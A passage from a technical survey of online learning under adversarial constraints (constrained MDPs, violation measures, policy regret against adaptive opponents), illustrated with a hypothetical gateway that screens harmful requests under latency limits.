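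Randomising does not help the controller, because $x$ is already an average. The argument also holds if the controller learns the cost of both actions after every round. Even an opponent who picks the future by tossing a coin, without watching the controller, has at least an even chance of causing a shortfall or an overrun of $T/4$.

The risky policy exceeds the limit early and complies overall only if later rounds offset the excess, which nobody can know in time. Researchers have avoided this result by making costs random, so that early rounds give information about later ones. They have also done so by no longer comparing the controller with policies that rely on later rounds to offset early violations, or by requiring only a fraction of the best reward.

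### Violations that cancel and violations that don't

$V_T$ lets good days pay for bad ones. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, give the example of a controller that is one unit under the limit in half the episodes and one unit over in the other half. Its cancelling violation is zero, although it was unsafe half the time. *Hard* violation counts only the overruns,

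$$V_T^{+}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{g_t(\pi_t),0\},$$

and equals $T/2$ in the same example.

The word "hard" has several meanings in this literature. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) distinguishes three: $V_T^{+}$ grows more slowly than $T$, $V_T^{+}$ stays below a constant no matter how long the run is, or the controller meets the limits in every episode.

Even the strictest of these applies to the *expected* cost of the day's policy. So under random traffic, the gateway's 9/19 policy has no hard violation, even though it lets through more than 2 harmful requests on about a third of days.

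### Random limits and a hostile objective

In another case, the opponent controls the objective, but the constrained costs follow a fixed probability distribution. At the gateway, this would mean that someone keeps changing which answers matter most or how long they take to produce, while harmful requests arrive at random. The proof above no longer works, because the constrained costs in the first half are now evidence about those in the second half.

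*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a controller can then learn even without knowing the transition probabilities at the start. With $L$ steps per episode, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, regret and cancelling violation are both at most of order $L|S|\sqrt{|A|T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The controller adjusts Lagrange multipliers and plans with the most favourable transition model consistent with its data. After each episode, it needs to see the rewards and costs of all states and actions, including those it did not visit.

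A controller can do better still if it starts with a policy that it knows to be safe. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, build on a method that meets the limits in every episode with high probability. Before each episode, the controller works out the highest cost $w$ that a promising new policy could plausibly have, given the data so far. If $w$ is above the limit $\ell$, it plays the safe policy, whose cost is at most $b$, with probability

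$$\lambda=\frac{w-\ell}{w-b},$$

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most $\lambda b+(1-\lambda)w=\ell$.

For the gateway, the safe policy is full screening everywhere, with $b=1$ and $\ell=2$. The promising policy screens lightly in all congested slots. Before any data arrive, that policy might let through as many as 20 harmful requests, so the controller uses full screening on 18 days out of 19. If traffic is random, the controller gradually learns that the true figure is 2.9, and $\lambda$ falls to 0.9/1.9, or 9/19. The controller moves from the policy that resists timing attacks to the one that is best for random traffic, while staying within the limit.

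A patient attacker can exploit a guarantee that covers only random costs. If harmful requests arrive evenly for months and then all move to congested slots, 20 get through on each day with light screening and 1 on each day with full screening, an average of 11 a day. The guarantee no longer applies because the attacker has stopped behaving randomly. An operator should rely on it only for limits that outsiders can't influence, such as the failure rate of hardware in a locked data centre.

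Starting with a barely safe policy used to lead to high regret. Always falling back on the starting policy gives regret of order $\sqrt T/d$, where $d$ is the margin by which that policy meets the limits. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first looks for a safer policy to fall back on, which reduces the regret to order $\sqrt T/\rho+1/(d\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest margin that any policy could achieve. With $d=0.01$, $\rho=0.5$ and a million episodes, the figure falls from 100,000 to 2,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays safe throughout can improve on this dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\rho$.

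### Comparing only with policies that are safe every day

When the opponent also sets the costs that are subject to limits, the controller can still learn if a policy counts as allowed only when it stays within the limit in *every* episode. An allowed policy then can't exceed the limit early and make up for it later. In the one-state example, the risky action exceeds the limit throughout the first half, so the only allowed policy is to play safe in every round, which earns no reward. A controller that always plays safe therefore has no regret and no violation.

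When an opponent chooses the costs but the rewards are random, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm achieves regret and hard violation of order $\sqrt T$ without Slater's condition. The controller sees the costs in full after each episode. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, obtain the same rates when the opponent chooses both costs and rewards. According to their comparison of earlier work, Roy and Das had already done this for problems small enough to list every state. Yu and colleagues' method handles very large state spaces, provided that rewards, costs and transitions are linear functions of features the operator knows.

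Both algorithms keep a running total of past overruns and penalize further ones by an amount that grows exponentially with that total. A few overruns add little to the penalty, but repeated ones soon make it outweigh any possible reward. In Yu and colleagues' version for hard violation, a day that the controller estimates to be within the limit does not reduce the total, so the controller can't use safe days to offset later overruns. A small deduction each day keeps the penalty from growing without bound.

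This comparison may set a very low standard. Suppose traffic at the gateway is random on 364 days of the year, and on one day all harmful requests arrive in congested slots. The 9/19 policy lets 11 of them through on that day, so it is no longer allowed. The best remaining fixed policy screens fully in 18/19 of congested cases all year. A controller could therefore cause 213 more late answers than necessary on each of the other 364 days and still have no regret.

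On some days, there may also be no policy that stays within the limit. If new wording gets past full screening 5% of the time, every policy exceeds the limit of 2. A single such day violates the assumption behind both results.

Zhu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small simulated problem with 3,000 episodes, but the "adversarial" costs were random draws from a set of seven values centred on zero. If each action's cost is drawn afresh every episode, no controller can predict it, and hard violation must grow in proportion to the number of episodes. They report slower growth, so either their description of the test is incomplete or the plotted violations cancel out. The test also had no opponent searching for costs that would hurt this particular controller.

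### Settling for a fraction of the best reward

*Best-of-both-worlds* algorithms handle both random and adversarial costs without needing to be set up for one or the other. If the costs are adversarial, the controller only has to achieve a fraction of the best reward.

The fraction comes from a simple mixture. Scale costs so that no action exceeds the limit by more than 1, and suppose some policy stays below the limit by at least $\rho$ in every episode. Play any other policy with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and this safe one the rest of the time. The expected overrun is at most

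$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot(-\rho)=0,$$

so the mixture is within the limit whatever the opponent does, and it earns at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the other policy's reward.

At the gateway, light screening in congested slots can exceed the limit by 18 requests, and full screening stays below it by 1. After scaling, $\rho=1/18$ and the fraction is 1/19. The mixture therefore screens lightly in one congested case out of 19. This is the same policy the operator could have worked out in advance to resist timing attacks. Light screening in all congested slots avoids 450 late answers a day compared with full screening everywhere, about 24 of which are guaranteed.

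*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest result of this kind. Its benchmark is a fraction of the best reward that any policy could earn, including policies that ignore the limits. Earlier algorithms were compared with a fraction of the best reward possible within the limits. The title refers to the violation bound, which holds without a safety margin. But the reward guarantee still depends on the margin. If no policy has one in the hostile case, $\rho$ and the guaranteed share of the reward are both zero.

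A guarantee about fractions also depends on what the operator counts as zero reward. If the gateway's reward counts every punctual answer, the best possible total is 9,950 a day, and 1/19 of that is 524, while full screening everywhere already delivers 9,500. The proof guarantees more than this fraction, because it shows that the controller competes with the whole mixture, including what the safe policy earns during its share of the time.

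### How WC-OPS works

Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, Weighted Constrained Optimistic Policy Search (WC-OPS), uses no Lagrange multipliers. In each episode, the controller does the following.

1. It plays the current policy and records the rewards, costs and transitions along the path it took. It learns nothing about actions it did not take.
2. It updates its estimates of the transition probabilities, with a margin of error for each that shrinks as visits accumulate.
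3. It updates the estimated cost of each action it took. The new estimate is $(1-\beta)$ times the old one plus $\beta$ times the latest observation, where $\beta=(1+\Gamma)/N$ and $N$ is the number of times it has taken that action in that state.
4. It lists the policies whose estimated cost, less an allowance for uncertainty, is within the limit.
5. From that list it picks a policy that would have done well on recent rewards and does not differ too much from the current one.

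The term $\Gamma$ in step 3 lets one algorithm cover both cases. It is zero while the total observed cost stays below a tolerance $C_t$, then rises with the excess, up to a cap. When $\Gamma=0$, the estimate is the plain average of all observations, which is right for random costs. A larger $\Gamma$ gives recent observations more weight.

For example, suppose an action has cost −0.2 on average over 100 visits and then starts to cost +1 every time. The plain average becomes positive only after 21 new observations, whereas the estimate with $\Gamma=9$ becomes positive after two. The controller begins to avoid the action once its estimate is positive, though the allowance in step 4 delays this somewhat in both cases.

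When costs are random, regret, cancelling violation and hard violation are all of order $\sqrt T$. When costs are hostile, there is a bound on cancelling violation but none on hard violation. An action that cost −1 on each of 1,000 visits could therefore cost +1 on each of the next 1,000, because the total would not exceed zero.

### Costs that change only a little

An attacker who interferes on a few days a year falls between the random and fully hostile cases. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms handle this case badly, because even mild interference can reduce their guarantee to a fraction of the best reward. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that weakens gradually as interference grows. It studies problems with a single state and measures interference by the total distance $D$ between each round's expected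 costs and the fixed set of costs that best fits the whole run. If the controller sees all costs and rewards after each round, regret and hard violation are at most of order $\sqrt T+D$, even if the controller does not know $D$.

In future A of the impossibility proof, the risky action's cost is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so $D=T$ and the bound gives no useful guarantee, as the proof requires. If an attacker can change one action's cost in only 20 of 10,000 rounds, $D$ is at most 40 and $\sqrt T$ is 100, so the attack adds less to the bound than the controller's ordinary learning errors do. If the controller sees only the costs of the actions it takes, the regret bound becomes $\sqrt T+D\sqrt T$, and the same attack can add up to 4,000.

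The table compares these guarantees, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. "Hostile" means the opponent may choose anything. The transitions are fixed in every row.

| Result | Objective | Limited costs | What the controller sees | Main assumption | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Hostile | Random | Everything, after each episode | Some policy complies; regular Lagrange multipliers | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, cancelling |
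| Zuo and Stradi | Hostile | Random | Only its own path | A known policy with margin $d$ | $\sqrt T/\rho+1/(d\rho)$ | None in any episode |
| Zhu and colleagues | Random | Hostile | All costs; rewards on its own path | Some policy complies in every episode | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, hard |
| Yu and colleagues | Hostile | Hostile | Everything, after each episode | Some policy complies in every episode; linear structure | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, hard |
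| Stradi and colleagues (WC-OPS) | Hostile | Random | Only its own path | Some policy complies | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, hard |
| Stradi and colleagues (WC-OPS) | Hostile | Hostile | Only its own path | Margin $\rho$ in every episode, for the regret bound | $\sqrt T$, against $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward | $\sqrt T$, cancelling |
| Stradi and colleagues (one state) | Hostile | Change by $D$ in total | Everything, after each round | Some policy has slack in every round | $\sqrt T+D$ | $\sqrt T+D$, hard |

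### How long the guarantees take to mean anything

A bound of order $\sqrt T$ can hide large constants. In WC-OPS, the tolerance that decides when the controller starts to react to hostile costs is

$$C_t=21\,L\,|X|\sqrt{2t\,|A|\ln\frac{2mT^2|X||A|}{\delta}},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states, $m$ the number of limits and $\delta$ sets the probability that the guarantee fails. Take a modest controller with 10 steps per episode, 50 states, 4 actions, one limit and $\delta=0.05$.

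The total cost can grow by at most $L$ per episode, so after $T$ episodes it is at most $LT$. It can exceed the tolerance only if $LT>C_T$, and squaring both sides gives

$$T>882\,|X|^2|A|\ln\frac{2mT^2|X||A|}{\delta}=8.82\times10^6\,\ln(8000\,T^2).$$

The two sides are equal at $T=4.3\times10^8$ episodes, where the logarithm is about 48.7. In any shorter run, $\Gamma$ stays at zero whatever the opponent does, so WC-OPS behaves exactly like an algorithm for random costs.

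The bounds take even longer to become informative. The bound on cancelling violation has the same form, with 61 in place of 21, and exceeds the worst possible violation until about 4 billion episodes. The regret bound for random costs exceeds the worst possible regret until about 380 billion episodes. At one episode per second, a service would reach the earlier point and these two after 14 years, 125 years and 12,000 years. A very large service that completes a thousand episodes per second would reach them after 5 days, 46 days and 12 years.

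The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, so smaller problems take much less time. The example gateway needs only four states (start, normal, congested and end) and two actions, and its tolerance becomes achievable after about 940,000 episodes. If the operator defines an episode as a single request instead of a day, that takes 11 days at one request per second.

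Yu and colleagues' bound has a similar problem. Besides the terms that grow with $\sqrt T$, it contains a fixed term of order $n^3L^4$, where $n$ is the number of features and $L$ is the number of steps per episode. With 20 features and 10 steps, this term is 80 million before constants and logarithms, which equals the worst possible violation over 8 million episodes.

These figures are proven bounds, and the algorithms may do much better in practice. In its main experiments, which used random costs, WC-OPS had regret comparable to that of a strong algorithm designed for such costs, and lower violation. An operator could replace the 21 with a much smaller number to make the controller react sooner. The proof would then no longer apply, and ordinary fluctuations might set off the reaction, so the operator would have to choose the number by testing it against simulated attacks.

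Feedback may be a more serious obstacle than time. All these algorithms need to observe the cost of at least the actions they took. A gateway can measure a late answer immediately, but it can't record the cost of a harmful request that its screen failed to recognise. The operator could later run full screening on a copy of all traffic without delaying anyone. This would reveal harmful requests that only light screening missed, but requests with new wording that defeats both screens would never enter the controller's estimates.

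### When the opponent changes the transitions

All these results assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed, even if the controller does not know them at first. An opponent can therefore change the cost of a congested slot but not the probability of congestion. The timing attack fits this assumption, but a flood of traffic does not because it makes congestion more likely.

The assumption that transitions are fixed is hard to remove. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps with two actions each, and the controller gets a reward of 1 only if it takes the right action at every step. With fixed transitions, the states can show whether it is still on the right path, so it can find the right actions with a few trials per step. An opponent who controls the transitions can swap the on-path and off-path states at random in every episode. The states then look random to the controller, and it can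 learn only from whether the whole sequence was right.

The controller can do no better than to try the $2^H$ sequences one by one. With 40 steps there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, and after 550 billion episodes the controller has at most an even chance of having found the right one. Yet a fixed policy that takes the right action at each step, regardless of the state, earns 1 in every episode. The regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ for an impractically long time.

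A limit can be just as hard to learn. If every wrong sequence of actions costs 1 and the right one costs nothing, one policy stays within a limit of zero in every episode, but any controller will exceed that limit in almost all of them. Comparing the controller only with policies that comply in every episode does not remove this difficulty.

The example depends on states that reveal nothing, but a real queue is more informative because its length is visible whatever caused it. The example also assumes that the controller sees only its own path. If the controller could see the full transition probabilities after each episode, it could work out the right actions. The example therefore rules out a general guarantee, but a controller may still learn to cope with a particular kind of flood. Zhu and colleagues mention methods that let transitions drift as long as the total change over the run is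 bounded. An operator who expects abrupt floods and can bound their size can still use the robust policies from the previous section, which need no learning and allow the transitions to change at every step within the set.

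## Can a controller learn against an opponent who adapts to its policy?

Suppose a service chooses each day between a relaxed policy and a strict one. Its opponent attacks the day after every relaxed day and never otherwise. The table shows the service's expected reward per day.

| Policy | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Over 1,000 days, a controller that is always relaxed earns 0.9 on the first day and 0.2 on each of the others, or 200.7 in total. A controller that is always strict never provokes an attack and earns 600, about 400 more. External regret doesn't measure this loss because it is calculated with the attacks fixed as they occurred against the relaxed controller. Under those attacks, the strict policy would earn 0.6 on the first day and 0.1 on every other day, or 100.5 in total. The relaxed policy earned more than that, so its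 external regret is zero.

A learning algorithm that keeps external regret low makes this problem worse. With or without an attack, the relaxed policy earns at least 0.1 more per day than the strict one, so each strict day adds at least 0.1 to external regret. If a controller's external regret after a million days is only 1,000, it was strict on at most 10,000 of them. It then earns at most about 0.21 a day, when it could have earned 0.6.

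Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe an extreme case in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Whenever an algorithm plays a certain action, the opponent responds by making every action equally bad on the next round. The algorithm finds this action and repeats it forever. Its external regret stops growing, but they object that it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

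### Policy regret

Let $r(\pi,\mu)$ be the expected reward of an episode in which the controller uses policy $\pi$ and the opponent uses $\mu$. As before, the opponent's policy in episode $t$ is $f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)$. *Policy regret* is

$$PR_T=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_t,f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)\big).$$

The first sum in policy regret uses the opponent's response if the controller had used $\pi$ from the start. External regret uses $f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)$ in that sum. The two measures agree if the opponent is oblivious. In the example, the relaxed controller's policy regret is 399.3.

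Policy regret is harder to keep low because the controller's records don't contain the opponent's response to a policy the controller has never used for long. Arora and colleagues studied policy regret in problems with a single state. Nguyen-Tang and Arora extended it to Markov games in 2024 and proved that learning fails or takes too long against several kinds of opponent.

### Opponents who defeat every learner

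An opponent with unlimited memory can force policy regret that grows in proportion to $T$. The proof by Nguyen-Tang and Arora relies only on the first episode. The controller knows nothing about the opponent yet, so it chooses some policy first with a probability $p>0$ that doesn't depend on the opponent. The opponent can attack forever if the controller starts with that policy, and never attack otherwise. With probability $p$, the controller then loses a fixed amount in every later episode whatever it does, while its external regret stays at zero throughout.

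An attacker who copies an AI service's screening model on the first day and tests attacks against the copy from then on would fit this description. The operator can shorten the attacker's memory by replacing the model, but cannot undo the theft of personal data.

Learning can still be infeasible against an opponent with limited memory if its response rule can change between episodes. Suppose an attacker has $L$ routines and secretly picks one for each episode without observing the controller. The controller then in effect faces one of $L$ environments without knowing which. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, some such problems take on the order of $(SA/L)^L/\varepsilon^2$ episodes before the controller can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For 20 states, 4 actions, 8 routines and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10 billion episodes, ignoring constants, or about 317 years at one per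 second.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require a *stationary* opponent, whose attacks depend on the controller's policy through a rule that never changes. This assumption excludes an attacker who gets better tools or learns from experience, so for a real service it can hold only for limited periods.

Learning can be too hard even against a stationary opponent who responds only to the current policy. Suppose the opponent's response is good for the controller under one secret policy and bad under all the others. Trying a wrong policy rules out only that policy, so the controller may have to try them all. If an operator chooses full or light screening for each hour of the day, there are $2^{24}$ policies, or about 16.8 million. Trying them all at one per day would take about 46,000 years.

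### Trying a few policies for long enough

A real attacker is unlikely to spare a service because of one particular timetable, but the example shows why the number of policies matters. An operator can limit the controller to a few preset policies. The controller then has to use each one long enough for the opponent to react.

In the example, suppose the controller chooses a policy for two days at a time. After a relaxed day, two strict days earn 0.7 and two relaxed days earn 0.4. After a strict day, two strict days earn 1.2 and two relaxed days earn 1.1. The strict policy is now better in both cases, so an ordinary learning algorithm that compares two-day blocks will learn to choose it.

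Arora and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. The controller uses one policy for a block of $\tau$ episodes, gives the average result to an ordinary learning algorithm, and lets that algorithm choose the policy for the next block. If the opponent remembers only the previous $m$ episodes, only the first $m$ episodes of a block can reflect an earlier policy. When $\tau>m$,

$$PR_T\le\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau,$$

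where $R(J)$ bounds the algorithm's external regret over $J$ blocks. The second term covers the episodes in which the opponent is still reacting to an earlier policy, and the third covers an incomplete last block.

EXP3, a standard algorithm that needs to see only the results of its own choices, has $R(J)=\sqrt{7Jk\ln k}$ with $k$ presets. With two presets, $m=1$ and a million days, blocks of 74 days give a bound of about 40,000, or 0.04 a day. Over 1,000 days, the best block length gives a bound of about 410, which exceeds the 400 at stake, so the guarantee is useless for a run that short.

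With the best block length, the bound grows like $T^{2/3}$. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no algorithm can do better in general when each switch between actions carries a penalty. The method allows the opponent's behavior to change over time as long as the opponent has limited memory, but it compares the controller only with the controller's own presets.

### Similar policies, similar responses

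A controller with millions of policies to choose from has to infer the opponent's response to one policy from its responses to others. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent *consistent* if its behaviour in a state and step depends only on what the controller's recent policies do in that state and step. Against a consistent opponent, the controller in the timetable example has to learn 48 responses, one for each combination of hour and screening level, instead of 16.8 million.

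For a consistent, stationary opponent who looks only at the present policy, their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Record the transitions and the opponent's actions.
2. For each state, step and action of the controller, keep every response that explains the records almost as well as the best one does.
3. For each policy, calculate the highest reward that these responses and the uncertainty about transitions allow.
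4. Use the policy with the highest figure for one episode.

If the policy performs worse than its estimated value, the new records lower the estimate, and the controller switches to another policy. With $H$ steps per episode and $B$ actions for the opponent, the bound on policy regret is of order $H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2BT}$, which grows like $\sqrt T$. For the 24-hour timetable and an attacker who either attacks or does not, the bound takes more than 300 years of daily episodes to fall below the worst possible regret, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

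If the opponent responds to the last $m$ policies, earlier policies still affect its behavior for $m-1$ episodes after each switch. A second algorithm therefore uses each policy for $m-1$ episodes without recording anything, then collects data under it for a longer period, and gradually discards the worse policies. It must be given an upper limit on $m$. Its bound also gets worse if some states are rare. If a state comes up in only one episode in 10,000, the main term is 100 times larger than if it came up in every episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, but they couldn't prove it.

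They consider consistency natural for an opponent who pursues its own interests rather than being simply malicious, but that is doubtful for an attacker who plans ahead. For example, an attacker might have 100 harmful requests to send each day and send them in whichever hours have the loosest screening. If the operator loosens screening in the evening, the morning attacks stop even though morning screening hasn't changed, so this attacker isn't consistent. An attacker with unlimited requests would be consistent if they decided what to do in each hour based only on that hour's screening.

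Even small departures from consistency keep the average loss per episode from shrinking to zero. If the opponent's response probabilities at a point can differ by a factor of up to $e^{\zeta}$ between policies that agree there, the bound gains a term proportional to $\zeta T$.

Listing every policy is impractical in a large system. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) obtains $\sqrt T$ policy regret in many large problems without listing every state, again by learning how the opponent responds. It assumes that results from a limited number of policies are enough to predict the results of the others.

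### When the controller can't see the attack

The algorithms for small games need to observe each of the opponent's actions. A gateway cannot always observe them, because a harmful request that passes looks like any other. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) removes this requirement. In its setting, both sides see only partial signals of the true state, and the controller doesn't see the opponent's actions.

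Two assumptions make learning possible. Different models of the service must lead to detectably different observations within a few steps, and the opponent's response must change smoothly with the controller's policy. If two policies differ slightly in the action the opponent would expect at some moment, given what it has seen so far, its responses at that moment may differ only by a proportional amount. Sang and Nguyen-Tang, whose 2025 work Arora discusses, gave a counterexample showing that some such condition is necessary. The attacker with 100 requests still violates the smoothness condition, because its morning response depends on screening later in the day.

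Arora's algorithm works in periods called epochs. In each epoch it does the following.

1. It fits a joint model of the service and the opponent to all past data, and keeps every model that fits almost as well.
2. It chooses the policy with the highest reward under any of these models.
3. It uses this policy for $m-1$ episodes, so that the opponent can adjust, and discards the data.
4. It keeps using the policy for up to $2^e$ further episodes, where $e$ is the number of the epoch. If the new data contradict the model behind the choice, the epoch ends early.

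Step 4 is essential because an optimistic planner favours policies it has little data on and epochs double in length, so one mistaken choice can last for a large part of the run. Arora gives an example in which a fixed schedule of epochs, without early stopping, leads to policy regret of at least $T/4$.

With early stopping, policy regret grows like $\sqrt{d_E T}$, apart from factors for episode length, memory and fitting the model. Here $d_E$ measures roughly how many policies the controller may have to try before it can predict the results of the others. No algorithm can improve on this dependence, even against an opponent with only one possible action, because the controller still has to find out which policy is best.

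The method also works if the opponent's memory fades. Suppose the weight the opponent gives each past policy is multiplied by $\gamma$ after every episode. The opponent then needs about $\ln(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes to adjust to a new policy. For $T=1{,}000$, this is about 76 episodes if $\gamma=0.9$ and 760 if $\gamma=0.99$, which leaves no time to compare policies in the second case.

These results concern how much data a controller needs, but finding the best policy may still take too much computation. Even with a known model, planning from partial observations is PSPACE-complete, and such problems are thought to be harder than those in NP. The reward also depends only on what the controller observes, so the algorithm cannot learn from harmful requests that get past both screens.

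### The best commitment and the worst case

If the opponent always chooses the best response to the current policy under its own objective, policy regret compares the controller with the leader in a leader-follower game. The leader earns $\max_\pi r(\pi,f(\pi))$ by announcing the best policy and keeping to it. A controller with low policy regret earns nearly this much without knowing the attacker's aims beforehand. However, an attacker whose best response involves planning ahead may be neither consistent nor smooth, so the $\sqrt T$ results above don't cover every leader-follower game, though testing a few presets in blocks still works.

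Another approach is to guarantee the value of a zero-sum game, which is the reward the controller could secure however the opponent chooses its moves. In an *uninformed* Markov game, the controller sees only its own action, its loss and the next state. The opponent can remember everything and may choose its policy after seeing the controller's.

Earlier work on these games had a regret bound of order $K^{2/3}$ after $K$ episodes. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced a more demanding benchmark, the value of the game when the opponent is limited to what it actually did. Its regret bound is of order $\sqrt{LK}$ if the opponent switches policy $L$ times, and $K^{2/3}$ at worst. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) improves the worst case to about $\sqrt K$. Over a million episodes, this lowers the bound on average regret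 per episode from 0.01 to 0.001, ignoring constants.

These guarantees hold against opponents with unlimited memory because they use a lower target, the best value a policy can secure in the worst case. In the relaxed–strict example, the worst case is an attack every day, in which the relaxed policy earns 0.2 and the strict one 0.1. A controller that always uses the relaxed policy therefore has no regret by this standard. But strictness deters this opponent, so a strict controller would earn 0.4 a day more.

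### Limits as well as rewards

No published work appears to bound policy regret and constraint violation together when the opponent responds to the controller's policy. The closest result may be in *Online Nonstochastic Control with Adversarial and Static Constraints* (Liu, Yang and Ying, 2023), which studies systems where past actions affect later states. Its algorithm keeps both constraint violation and regret against the best linear controller that satisfies the constraints growing more slowly than $T$.

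That field also uses the term "policy regret", but with a different meaning. In *Non-stationary Online Learning with Memory and Non-stochastic Control* (2021), the comparison controller goes through the states its own actions would have produced, but faces the same disturbances as the learner. This suits a drone in gusty wind, because the wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy.

Combining the two guarantees is hard partly because nobody knows in advance which policies comply. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* judges policies by the average costs that actually occurred in the run. With a responding opponent, let $g(\pi,\mu)$ be the expected cost minus the limit. The policies that count as allowed are then those with

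$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g\big(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)\big)\le 0.$$

To find out whether a policy stays within the limit, the controller has to use it long enough to provoke the attacks, and may break the limit in the process.

Falling back on a safe policy is also less reliable against an opponent who adapts. Suppose the strict policy stays 0.1 below a cost limit without an attack and goes 0.2 above it under attack. A controller that always uses the strict policy is never attacked, so it stays within the limit every day. A controller that tries the relaxed policy for one day is attacked on its next strict day and exceeds the limit. A safe fallback must therefore meet the limit under every attack that the controller's experiments could provoke.

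The linear program and the usual argument for Lagrange multipliers also need a mixture of policies to have the weighted average of the policies' total rewards and costs. This can fail when the attacker adapts. If the controller in the example is relaxed at random with probability $q$ each day, its long-run average reward is $0.6-0.2q-0.2q^2$. At $q=1/2$ this is 0.45, but the average of the two pure policies' rewards is 0.40. Costs can curve in the same way, or jump if the attacker reacts only above some threshold.

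*Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) traces the impossibility result for adversarial limits to work on two-player games. The result also applies when an unrestricted opponent adapts to the controller's policy. It doesn't rule out success against a stationary opponent with a short memory, because each policy's average cost then settles at a fixed value.

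In that case, a simple test of $N$ presets gives a rough guarantee on both regret and violation. The controller uses each preset until the opponent has adjusted, measures the preset's reward and cost over $n$ more episodes, and then keeps the best one that appears to comply. With $n=(T/N)^{2/3}$, regret and violation are each at most of order $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}+Nm$, ignoring logarithms. For ten presets and a million episodes, the measurements take about 2% of the run and are accurate to roughly 0.02. But an attacker who knows about the test can hold back until it ends, so the operator would have to keep measuring.

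### Secrecy, randomness and slow changes

Hiding the policy from the attacker would gain the operator less than a day, unless the gateway recognises and blocks the attacker's test requests. The attacker would want to know whether harmful requests in congested slots have an 11% or a 2% chance of passing the gateway. About 70 test requests are enough to tell the two apart, with roughly a 5% chance of error either way, and the attacker has 100 requests a day.

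Keeping the policy secret also makes the attacker harder to learn about. While the attacker is still working out the policy, its responses change from day to day, so its behavior isn't stationary. Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already knows the policy.

A delay in the attacker's reaction may help the controller for a time. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) studies an adversary who learns of interventions only after a fixed delay, and treats the delay as a limit on the adversary's effective memory. But its bound is on external regret, and a delay alone doesn't make an adversary forget. In the relaxed–strict example, if the attacker reacted ten days late, a relaxed service would have about ten good days before the attacks began.

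Private random draws do not hide a learning rule either, if the attacker can later see which actions the controller took. EXP3 calculates each round's action probabilities from its past choices and their results, so an attacker who sees both can repeat the calculation. As Arora and colleagues point out, the attacker can then set each action's loss equal to its current probability. The probabilities become equal, so with two actions EXP3 loses about half a point per round, whereas the average loss would have shrunk towards zero if the controller had always taken the same action. Hiding past choices would make this attack harder.

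Slow policy changes help the controller measure how the opponent responds, but they also give the opponent time to study each policy. An attacker who needs only 70 requests to adapt will have done so on the first day, so keeping a policy in place longer does the operator little extra harm. An attacker who needs a month to work out a policy might never manage it if the policy changes every week. The controller would then never observe how that attacker responds to a long-running policy, so it would have no data for estimating its policy regret.

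## Which latency limits can be enforced against an adversary?

The learning guarantees above concern averages over many episodes, and most depend on how the attacker reacts. Some latency limits hold however the attacker reacts. For example, if a gateway admits at most eight requests a second from a group of customers, and the servers can always process more than eight a second, no attacker in that group can make the queue grow forever, whatever they know about the controller.

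### Promises about one request and promises about many

Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, separates the parts of a service-level objective that a controller can enforce request by request from the part it can only estimate. Three promises belong to the enforceable part:

- *Admission.* In every one-second window, the service admits the first $B$ requests from a protected class, or all of them if fewer arrive.
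- *Completion.* Every request admitted under that quota finishes by its deadline.
- *Dropping.* The service drops a request only if it could not have met its deadline anyway.

If the service breaks one of these promises, the violation can be proved from its log up to that moment, and no later event can undo it. The controller alone decides admission, but completion also depends on the servers. At time $t$, the controller may drop a request with deadline $D$ only if $t+L>D$, where $L$ is an estimate that must never exceed the request's true running time. If $L$ is too high, the controller drops requests it could have served.

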